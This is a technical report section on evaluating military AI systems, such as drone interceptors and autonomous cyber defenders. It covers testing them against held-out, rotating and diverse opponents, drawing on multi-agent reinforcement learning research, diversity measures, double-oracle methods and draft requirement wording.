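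### Experiments with held-out opponents

In an early experiment, described in *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems*, Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2018) trained 25 simulated four-legged wrestling robots. They chose five as training opponents, five for validation and five for the final test, much like the division into development, decision and sealed opponents. New wrestlers came to win almost 100% of their matches against the training opponents but won less often against the test opponents. Those that also received a numerical summary of how each opponent behaved did better against the test opponents.

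The same researchers measured the gap in a cooperative game, where a "speaker" sends a short message to guide a "listener" to a landmark. A score nearer zero means the listener finished closer. Ordinary speakers scored −11.66 with familiar listeners and −18.99 with held-out ones. Speakers that received a summary of the listener's behaviour scored −11.77 and −17.20. A programme that chose speakers by their scores with familiar listeners would therefore have picked the ordinary ones, which did slightly better with those listeners but worse with held-out ones.

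Both experiments probably understate the gap that a military system would face. All 25 wrestlers had the same type of body and came from the same training project, so the test opponents were new only in a narrow sense. A split by origin would have put them in the same group as the training opponents.

Held-out opponents can also be too strong or too weak to be informative. *Honor of Kings Arena* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses a battle game in which each player controls a hero with particular skills. An agent trained against one scripted hero won 90% of its matches against that hero, but its win rate dropped sharply when the same kind of script controlled other heroes. Even agents trained against five opponents won no matches against two of the heroes, while they won nearly every match against some others. Wei and colleagues dealt with this by supplying opponents at several skill levels,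 and a custodian could do the same by keeping an easier and a harder version of each sealed attack.

The most developed test suite of this kind is DeepMind's Melting Pot. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes more than 80 test scenarios built from 21 games for two to 16 players. Developers may train their agents in the games as much as they like. During the test, the agents can no longer learn, and they meet a "background population" of players they have never trained with.

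Leibo and colleagues made these players with little effort. The designers chose a behaviour for each player, such as helping to clean a shared river only when others were cleaning it. They used reinforcement learning to train simple behaviours, then combined these with a few lines of code. They watched each candidate for 10 to 30 games and rejected any that did not behave as intended. A defence laboratory with a good simulator could produce held-out attackers in the same way, including a drone that comes in low only after another has drawn the camera up. But opponents from one laboratory reflect that laboratory's ideas about what an attack looks like.

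Several agents did well in training and badly in the test. In a game called Stag Hunt, players gain most if they all cooperate, but anyone who cooperates with an uncooperative partner loses out. Agents trained to maximise the group's total reward scored about as well in training as agents trained to maximise their own. In the test, the group-reward agents scored closer to a player that moves at random, because they had trained only with cooperative partners and uncooperative ones could exploit them.

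A low score against a held-out opponent may mean only that the opponent is very hard to beat. Melting Pot also includes a check for this, which few test programmes have. Leibo and colleagues trained an extra agent directly against each test population to estimate what score was achievable. The custodian of the sealed opponents could do the same in simulation with a copy of the interceptor, then delete the copy. If the copy learns to stop 85% of the sealed attacks and the real interceptor stops 40%, the sealed opponents are beatable and the developers' patches have missed something. The estimate can be too low, because in some of the games the extra agent failed to learn against strong opponents and did worse than the ordinary agents.

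### Contests that developers tried to win

Leibo and colleagues tested standard algorithms, which were not designed to exploit the test. A later contest using Melting Pot gave people a reason to exploit it. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23 teams took part and that the final phase used 51 held-out scenarios. The organisers reported that the winner had submitted hand-written rules tailored to particular games. Tešić and colleagues found that the top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that required no cooperation. They suggest that at least one leading team may have aimed for those scenarios.

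*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) assumes that agents already know the physical environment, so that it can isolate the effect of unfamiliar players. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it also lets a developer gain points by mastering the map. An interceptor firm could similarly learn the test range's hills, radio noise and launch points, and do well against a sealed red team for reasons that would not apply at another base. Holding out the opponents is not enough if everything else in the test is familiar, as researchers also showed when they shuffled the cyber defenders' inputs.

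A successor, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025), applies the approach to agents built on large language models. It describes a 2024 contest with five simulated social settings, including haggling and collective action by workers. Entrants tried their agents on public scenarios and received feedback during development. For the evaluation, the organisers ran the final entries on held-out scenarios, ranked them, and matched the top five against one another. Entrants submitted only the code around the language model, so nobody could win by paying for a stronger model.

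Smith and colleagues report that the agents fell significantly short of reliable cooperation with strangers, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. Poor results on held-out scenarios do not by themselves prove overfitting, because the tasks may be hard with any partner. Both contests also reward cooperation, so their scores are weak evidence of how far an interceptor's performance would fall against held-out opponents. The contests are better evidence that organisers can withhold opponents from many competing developers, and that some developers will look for any information left unprotected.

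### Rotating the red team

A programme that cannot keep opponents in reserve may instead replace its red team every few months. Each rotation uses up one held-out opponent, because after a new team's first visit the developers have its logs and start patching against it.

This makes each team's first visit the most informative part of the record. In the invented example below, a new team arrives each quarter and stays for three months. The figures are the percentages of attacks stopped on each team's first and last visits.

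| Quarter | Patches carry over | Patches do not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 → 88 | 50 → 88 |
| 2 | 66 → 91 | 52 → 89 |
| 3 | 78 → 93 | 49 → 90 |

If a report gave only the results of the last visit in each quarter, both cases would look excellent. In the right-hand column, though, the developers have to start again with each new team, as they would with an enemy.

A system can also look better than it should on a new team's first visit. The team does not yet know the system, so it may fly obvious attacks that the interceptor stops easily. The Go expert who copied attacks on KataGo by hand needed more than 20 attempts with one variant of the ring, and the F-16 pilot Banger lasted longer against Heron's agent only after he changed his tactics in the fifth fight. A visiting team that fails after two days of flying might have succeeded with more time.

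The remedy is to have the new team fly twice. It first flies knowing only what an enemy would know at the start of a war. It flies again after several weeks with the interceptor's manual, a copy of its software in a simulator and recordings of how it moves. The first score applies to an unprepared enemy, and the second to one who has captured or studied the interceptor. Testers should leave the previous red team's attacks out of the briefing, because a team that has watched its predecessor's best dives is likely to fly more dives.

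A new team may also differ little from the last one, for example if its pilots took the same course and fly the same two models of drone. Range rules and a shared threat document can narrow the difference further, as happened to the red force in Millennium Challenge. Before paying for a rotation, the programme should ask what the new team can do that the old one could not, which requires a way to measure how opponents differ.

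Changing teams also makes progress harder to read, since a different score may come from the system or from the team. A short overlap solves much of this. In the month of the handover, both teams fly against both the old and the new version of the interceptor:

| Attacks stopped | Version 8 | Version 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing team | 85% | 92% |
| Incoming team | 60% | 58% |

Without the overlap, the programme would have seen a fall from 85% with version 8 to 58% with version 9, and might have blamed the latest patch. The full table shows that the incoming team does better against both versions, and that the patch gained seven points against the outgoing team and nothing against the incoming one. The overlap requires twice as many sorties for a month, and sampling error could account for differences this small unless both teams fly a great many.

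Former red teams should return periodically to retest the system, because developers who patch only against the current team may undo earlier repairs. If bringing them back is too expensive, scripts of their most successful attacks can be used instead, though these are less flexible.

Rotation stops providing held-out results when the programme runs out of new teams. With four teams and one visit a quarter, all four have visited within a year, and the programme then has, in effect, a fixed red team with four parts. That is broader than a single team and harder to fit the system to, but the score no longer shows how the system would do against a fifth team. This is likely to happen because red teams are scarce. It would be sensible to save at least one team for acceptance testing before committing the others to the rotation.

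### A comparison with bug bounties

None of the experiments with held-out opponents tested rotating red teams, so the case for rotation rests mainly on reasoning. Bug bounties are a useful comparison. In a bug bounty, a company pays outside researchers for each security flaw they report. If anyone can take part, the software faces a changing group of attackers instead of one fixed team.

Newcomers plausibly help because a researcher's skills and habits of thought are likely to suit some bugs better than others. After a while, the researcher has probably found most of the bugs those skills can uncover, while a newcomer may quickly spot one the first would never have noticed. By this reasoning, a test range would do better to replace its five house pilots than to pay them to fly for another year.

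The point about individual attackers probably transfers to red teams, because pilots too have habits and a limited repertoire, but the benefit is probably not the same size. Bounty researchers choose which programmes to join and leave when the work stops paying, whereas a red team flies when it is told to. Thousands of people can attack a website from home at little cost to its owner, but each new red team needs drones, airspace and security clearances. A programme might therefore see diminishing returns from its old team without being able to bring in enough new ones to compensate.

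The number of bugs found also does not measure how well the software resists new attackers. Fixing one software bug often leaves the rest of the program unchanged, whereas retraining an interceptor against a new team can weaken it against an old one. So even if new attackers find flaws that familiar ones miss, a system patched against a succession of red teams may not end up stronger against the next. To test this directly, researchers could give two groups of developers the same interceptor and the same number of sorties, have one group face a fixed team and the other a rotating one, and then test both interceptors against a team that neither group has faced.

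## Opponent diversity in training and as a test requirement

Before paying for another red team, a programme needs a way to tell whether that team would behave differently from the ones it has already used. Developers need the same check in training, where software can generate thousands of attackers overnight.

### What makes two opponents different

Different names and origins are the easiest differences to check, but they don't guarantee different attacks. Testers can ask where the pilots trained, who wrote the scripts and which drones they fly, yet two teams from different countries may both rely on the steep dive. A shared origin is more useful as a warning, because opponents with a common background may all overlook the same attack, as the related attackers in the Go experiment may have done.

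Testers can also compare opponents' behavior using records of their flight paths, speeds and timing. This shows when two teams use the same tactic, such as diving, but it can exaggerate small differences. For example, a drone that wobbles as it approaches has an unusual flight path but may be no harder to hit.

A sponsor most wants to know which systems each opponent defeats. If two attackers beat and lose to the same interceptors, the second attacker adds little to the test. But the two may win for different reasons. One may dive from above the camera's view while the other jams a radio link, and a better camera mount would stop only the diving attacker.

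*Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) distinguishes behavioural diversity (differences in conduct) from response diversity (differences in results). It notes that researchers have no consistent definition of diversity, and proposes using both together.

### A measure that discounts copies

*Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) measures diversity from a table of results. In the invented table below, four attacks each meet four interceptors. An entry of 1 means the attack usually gets through, and −1 means the interceptor usually stops it.

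| Attack | Interceptor 1 | Interceptor 2 | Interceptor 3 | Interceptor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep dive | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Low approach | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Decoy, then attacker | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Hovering drone | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If M is the table, the measure is

diversity = Tr(I − (MMᵀ + I)⁻¹)

Each entry of MMᵀ compares two attacks by multiplying their results against each interceptor and adding up the products. The entry is 4 if their results are identical and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree. I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal. The formula gives the average number of opponents drawn by a random method that rarely picks two similar ones together.

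For k attacks with identical results in this table, the formula reduces to 4k ÷ (4k + 1). Any two different rows here agree exactly half the time, so each new kind of attack adds a full 0.8.

| Opponents | Diversity |
|---|---|
| One steep dive | 0.80 |
| Ten steep dives | 0.98 |
| A dive and a low approach | 1.60 |
| A dive, a low approach and a decoy attack | 2.40 |
| All four attacks | 3.20 |

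Ten diving pilots therefore count as about one opponent, and a thousand would still score less than 1. Near-copies add little more than exact copies. Perez Nieves and colleagues give the example of two rock-paper-scissors players. One picks rock 99% of the time and scissors 1%, and the other picks rock 98% of the time and scissors 2%. Adding the second player to the group barely raises its diversity.

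The hovering drone adds as much diversity under this measure as the low approach, even though it loses to every interceptor. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem with a measure called effective diversity, which counts only players that belong to the Nash equilibrium and adds up how strongly they beat one another. Adding a second copy of scissors leaves the total unchanged, and so does adding a player that loses in a new way. However, effective diversity requires players that can all face each other, and attack drones do not fight attack drones. A test programme could instead count only attacks that beat at least one interceptor in the table.

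The choice of interceptors also matters. The dive, the low approach and the decoy attack would look identical if the table included only interceptor 1. Balduzzi and colleagues make the same point about rock-paper-scissors, where anyone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was better. They add that, without further assumptions, results from a limited group of players don't support strong conclusions about the whole game. A high diversity score therefore shows that the opponents differ from one another, but not how much of the enemy's repertoire they cover.

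### Pools, weighted practice and leagues

The simplest way to train against varied opponents is to save old ones and practise against all of them, as in the hall of fame method. Balduzzi and colleagues compared this with other methods in Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides ten coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. Training against a uniform pool of past players did about as well as training against their equilibrium mix, and both did far better than the last player produced by self-play.

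Much of that advantage may come simply from keeping old players. When Balduzzi and colleagues counted every player that self-play had produced, the collection slightly outperformed both other methods in Blotto. In a second game, the collection still came last, but by a smaller margin. A military programme could get some of this benefit with little effort by keeping every old version.

A uniform pool wastes practice on opponents the system already beats. Developers can instead choose each opponent with a probability that depends on how often the system still loses to it. If x is the system's win rate against an opponent, one possible weight is

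w = (1 − x)²

| Opponent | System's win rate | Weight | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep dive | 95% | 0.0025 | 1% |
| Low approach | 80% | 0.04 | 10% |
| Decoy attack | 40% | 0.36 | 89% |

The system can forget how to beat an opponent it almost never practices against. The weights that set practice time correct for this only if the developers keep measuring win rates against every opponent in the pool, including those that seem harmless.

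DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, combined weighted practice with a league of players with different roles. The main players trained to beat everyone in the league. Other players, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses either in the current main players or in the league as a whole. An exploiter needed only one unusual attack that worked, not general skill at StarCraft. A copy of it then joined the league, and the main players had to learn to stop the attack. Some exploiters were periodically reset to their starting point, which made them less likely to spend all of training refining one idea.

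Most military red teams try to fight as a particular enemy would, while an exploiter is free to use any attack that beats the current version of the system. A programme could use both, with the red team representing the expected enemy.

Researchers disagree about whether new players should build on their strengths or overcome their weaknesses. Balduzzi and colleagues trained each useful player only against those it already beat or tied with, to sharpen its speciality. This produced the strongest groups in both of their games. Perez Nieves and colleagues object that AlphaStar's developers found it more important to overcome weaknesses. They also point to a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move that narrowly beats the other three. A search that only sharpens existing strengths can cycle among rock, paper and scissors without ever trying the fourth move. A red team could similarly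 perfect three specialised attacks and miss a plainer one that works moderately well against everything.

Perez Nieves and colleagues instead reward a new player both for winning and for increasing the group's diversity. They tested this method on recorded results among 888 AlphaStar players. With fewer than 50 players, it reached lower exploitability than any other method they compared. A small, well-chosen group can apparently cover most of what a much larger one can do. But the opponents in this test came from the same 888 players, so the test provides little evidence about how such a group would handle an attack that none of them used.

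### The double oracle

A method called the double oracle chooses new opponents systematically. An oracle here is any procedure that returns the best response to a given opponent, and each side has one. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. Take the policies found so far for each side and compute a Nash equilibrium between them. This gives each side a mix of policies and says how often to use each.
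2. Find each side's best response to the other side's mix.
3. Add any new policies to the table and repeat. If neither side can improve, stop.

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand. A win scores 1 and a loss scores -1, and both sides begin with only rock. Exploitability is the average amount the best response wins against the current mix.

| Tactics in the table | Equilibrium mix | Best response | Exploitability |
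|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing does better | 0 |

Adding paper doubles the number of tactics but leaves exploitability at 1, because a player who always picks paper is as easy to beat as one who always picks rock. Exploitability falls to 0 only when scissors is added too. (Perez Nieves and colleagues add up both players' exploitability, so their values would be 2, 2 and 0.) A programme could likewise add several red teams, see no improvement in its worst result and conclude that variety does not help, when one more opponent would have improved it.

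The double oracle avoids the endless cycling described earlier because it keeps old policies and mixes them. An interceptor, for example, could mix two search patterns by choosing between them at random before each engagement, so that an attacker could not predict which one it would use.

When both oracles are exact, the method always reaches an equilibrium of the whole game. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* notes that finding an exact best response is intractable in a large cyber-defence game. Policy Space Response Oracles, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced along with their cross-play measure, therefore use reinforcement learning to find a good response instead of the best one. Even that is difficult on a computer network because, as *CyGym* (2025) explains, a single move may apply to any combination of devices, and 13 computers give 8,192 combinations.

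An approximate search can stop even though a better attack exists, a limitation it shares with the trained attackers described earlier.

### Multiple Response Oracles in cyber defence

The Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, funded by Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, has tried this approach on the simulated networks described earlier. It supported more than £20 million of research over four years, according to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025). *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (Miles, Farmer and colleagues, 2024) reports an early finding that most projects had used five or fewer networks or adversaries, and that this led to overfitting. One project began to develop learning attackers because its defenders had overfitted to scripted ones.

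BAE Systems developed the programme's version of the double oracle, called Multiple Response Oracles. In each round, each side can train several new policies by different methods, and all of them join the table. This helps when nobody knows in advance which method will find the best response. Miles gives the exploitability of the defenders at the start and end:

| Simulator | How red learned | Initial exploitability | Final exploitability |
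|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE Challenge 2 | Reinforcement learning | 39.52 | −12.50 |
| PrimAITE | Genetic algorithm | 0.01938 | 0.0036 |

The two simulators keep score on different scales, so only the change within each row means anything. In PrimAITE, red could still improve slightly at the end. In CAGE Challenge 2, the final figure is below zero, which needs some explanation. The calculation is

exploitability = red's score with a newly trained attacker − red's score with its current attackers

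True exploitability cannot be negative against a frozen defender, because red can always keep its current attackers. A result of −12.50 means that the search found no better attacker, and that the new one did 12.50 points worse than those red already had. A less capable search would have produced a lower number, so −12.50 is no more reassuring than −1. Miles describes the change as a 132% reduction, but true exploitability cannot fall by more than 100%.

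In *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025) show how far such a search can mislead. They ran the method on CAGE Challenge 2 with two kinds of defender. One was the challenge's winning entry with the part that recognised the two scripted attackers switched off, and the other read the network as a graph. A full round of training took about a day, so they started new agents from ones they had already trained.

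In rounds 11 to 20, neither side found a significant improvement, and the search appeared to have finished. Palmer and colleagues then trained one more attacker from a random starting point, with more than three times as much practice. Red's score rose from 27.30 to 93.05. After this attacker was added to the table, blue could counter it by changing how often it used each of its policies, and red's score fell to 29.75. Further searches found nothing significantly better.

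Ten quiet rounds had therefore failed to reveal an attacker that more than tripled red's score. That attacker had both a fresh start and longer practice, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. A later comparison has the same limitation. Attackers trained from scratch, with one long run for each of two methods, scored 28.6 and 29.5, while averages over ten shorter runs from an existing attacker were between 24.2 and 24.9. A tester should train attackers from scratch and for longer, since an attacker developed from earlier ones may inherit their blind spots.

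Palmer and colleagues' final mix of defenders did much better than their original graph-based defender against the attacker trained to beat that original defender, scoring −21.96 compared with −117.82. Against the original defender, the attacker held administrator access to one important computer for about 60% of the game and forced the defender to keep restoring it. However, this attacker had been in the table since the second round, so the improvement was measured against an opponent used in development.

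On CAGE Challenge 4, a larger network with several defenders working together, the gains were smaller. The original defenders scored −448.24 against an attacker trained to beat them. After five rounds, blue's equilibrium score was about −412. Palmer and colleagues again trained attackers from scratch, but this time the new attackers could not match the existing ones. Training from scratch doesn't always find something new, but it is worth the extra days because of the earlier surprising result.

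These attackers also share a limitation that more training would not remove. Palmer and colleagues set red's reward to the exact opposite of blue's, so red gained nothing from damage that blue's score did not count. In Mujtaba and colleagues' experiment, where the ordinary score left out three sensitive servers, an attacker rewarded this way would have had no reason to attack them. Someone other than the defender's designers should therefore write the goal for at least one red learner.

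### Military attempts to generate opponents

Military research programmes have wanted more varied opponents for some time, although their published aims are much clearer than their results.

DARPA's COMBAT programme set out to replace the predictable enemy in US Army war games, where, according to DARPA, human red teams rely on long-established tactics. COMBAT was meant to model an enemy brigade that adapts to what US forces do, and to offer commanders several possible enemy plans with reasons for each. DARPA now lists the programme as complete, but the programme description gives no results, such as how often the software found a plan that human red teams had missed.

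*A3GENT*, from the Automotive Research Center at the University of Michigan, describes a newer project for the US Army. The project began in 2025 and is developing adaptive enemies to test virtual crew members, which are AI systems that help to operate vehicles. Researchers at the University of Central Florida lead it, with colleagues at the University of Toledo. Their stated aim is an adversary that behaves unpredictably, so that virtual crew members do not overfit to particular strategies. They also plan to feed live intelligence into the simulation, which would let the opponents change as the real threat does.

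The project's 2026 publications include a simulator for testing autonomous control software under attack and a method for training opponents in ground combat. The centre gives their titles but no results. The important result would be whether training a virtual crew member against these adversaries improves its performance against an opponent from outside the project.

In the 2000s, Singapore's DSO National Laboratories worked on automated red teaming, in which a program repeatedly ran a simulated battle and varied the red force's settings, such as how aggressively its units advanced and how closely they stayed together. An evolutionary search kept the settings that did the most damage to blue's plan. This method can test far more variations than a human team could, but it can only vary the settings the simulation provides. If no setting allows red to send a decoy, the search will never find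 a decoy attack. The search also tends to converge on the single most damaging opponent, so testers who want varied opponents have to reward variety separately.

The British programme has measured some benefit from training defenders on a variety of networks. Its researchers used the language model GPT-4 to design 80 networks and kept 20 of them for evaluation. Miles, Farmer and colleagues report that defenders did better on those 20 as the number of training networks rose from 1 to 5 to 20. All the defenders faced the same population of attackers, so the experiment does not show whether more varied attackers would also help. Frazer-Nash writes that BAE Systems has also been working with teams from DARPA's CASTLE programme to test defenders against unseen adversaries, and that another contractor would carry out the programme's first exercise with a human red team.

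### Possible wording for a requirement

None of the rules described earlier requires a programme to use varied opponents. A requirement for the interceptor could read as follows:

1. The frozen system must face at least six families of opponent that its developers have not trained or patched against. Two opponents belong to different families only if both their recorded behaviour and their results against a set of reference systems differ by an agreed margin.
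2. At least three of the families must come from organisations that share no staff, training or software with one another or with the developer.
3. At least one opponent must learn by attacking a frozen copy of the system, in several attempts, including some from a fresh start. The test report must state what the opponent knew and how many engagements it had.
4. The report must give the result for each family, not just the average.

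The first clause counts families because ten copies of one attack test little more than one copy does. It is deliberately strict, since attacks must differ in both behaviour and results to count as separate families. A diving drone and a jammer that beat the same reference interceptors would count as one family, even though they win for different reasons. Testers could separate them by adding a reference interceptor with a better camera, which would stop the diving drone but not the jammer.

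Six families is a compromise. Even if testers could draw six at random and the interceptor beat them all, up to 39% of all families could still beat it, by the earlier formula for perfect records. The third clause therefore requires an opponent that searches for weaknesses. The second clause requires independent origin to cover attacks that both the search and the developer's own red team would miss.

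The developers will need other opponent families to train against. They could reasonably generate most of these in simulation and save the independent human teams for evaluation.

### How the requirement could fail

A supplier paid by the number of families has an incentive to make small differences look large. It could change the drones' colour, add a wobble to the flight path or vary the speed by a few per cent. Comparing results should catch these changes, but a supplier who knew the reference interceptors could design weak attacks that each lose to a different one. The test authority should therefore keep the reference interceptors secret and count a family only if it beats at least one of them. It also has to fly each attack enough times that chance does not make two copies look different.

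Opponents generated in one simulator are limited by what that simulator contains. If it doesn't model radio jamming, none of them will jam, however many there are. Worse, they may all exploit the same error in its physics. Diversity scores from the same simulator cannot reveal this, because the error also affects the reference interceptors' results. Real flights can expose such errors, but attacks that the simulator leaves out have to come from another source, such as human pilots or a second simulator built by a different organisation.

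Requiring good results against every family could also produce an over-cautious system. Suppose one interceptor stops 90% of dives and 50% of low approaches, while another stops 65% of both. Under a rule based only on the worst result, the second would win. But if nine attacks in ten are dives, the first stops 86% of all attacks and the second only 65%. The second is better against an enemy who will discover the low approach and keep using it, but perhaps not against hobbyists who stray over a base. The requirement should therefore set a minimum for each family and otherwise judge systems by their average result, weighted by the expected threat.

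A test in which everything is hostile also distorts the results, because an interceptor that attacks whatever flies would score very well. The test should include friendly drones and birds, with a penalty for hitting them.

The most serious practical objection is cost, since testing six families at 50 sorties each takes 300 sorties. Even then, the lowest result will usually understate the interceptor's true performance against that family. If the interceptor really stops 70% of attacks from every family, the lowest of the six results will average about 62% by chance alone. This is the reverse of the selection error that inflates the score of the best of many versions. The remedy is to fly the family with the lowest result again before failing the system.

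Simulation requires fewer resources per engagement, but the number of pairings grows quickly. If each side adds one policy a round, the table has about 400 pairings after 20 rounds. Filling it takes about 40,000 games at the 100 games per pairing that Palmer and colleagues used, in addition to the training. That is practical for a network simulator but may not be for a detailed model of sensors and flight.

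A programme for a cheap drone probably cannot meet the full requirement. It could reduce the number of families to three but keep at least one independent team and an attacker that learns from scratch. Cutting either to fund more scripted families would be a poor trade, because the developers can already script every attack they have thought of.
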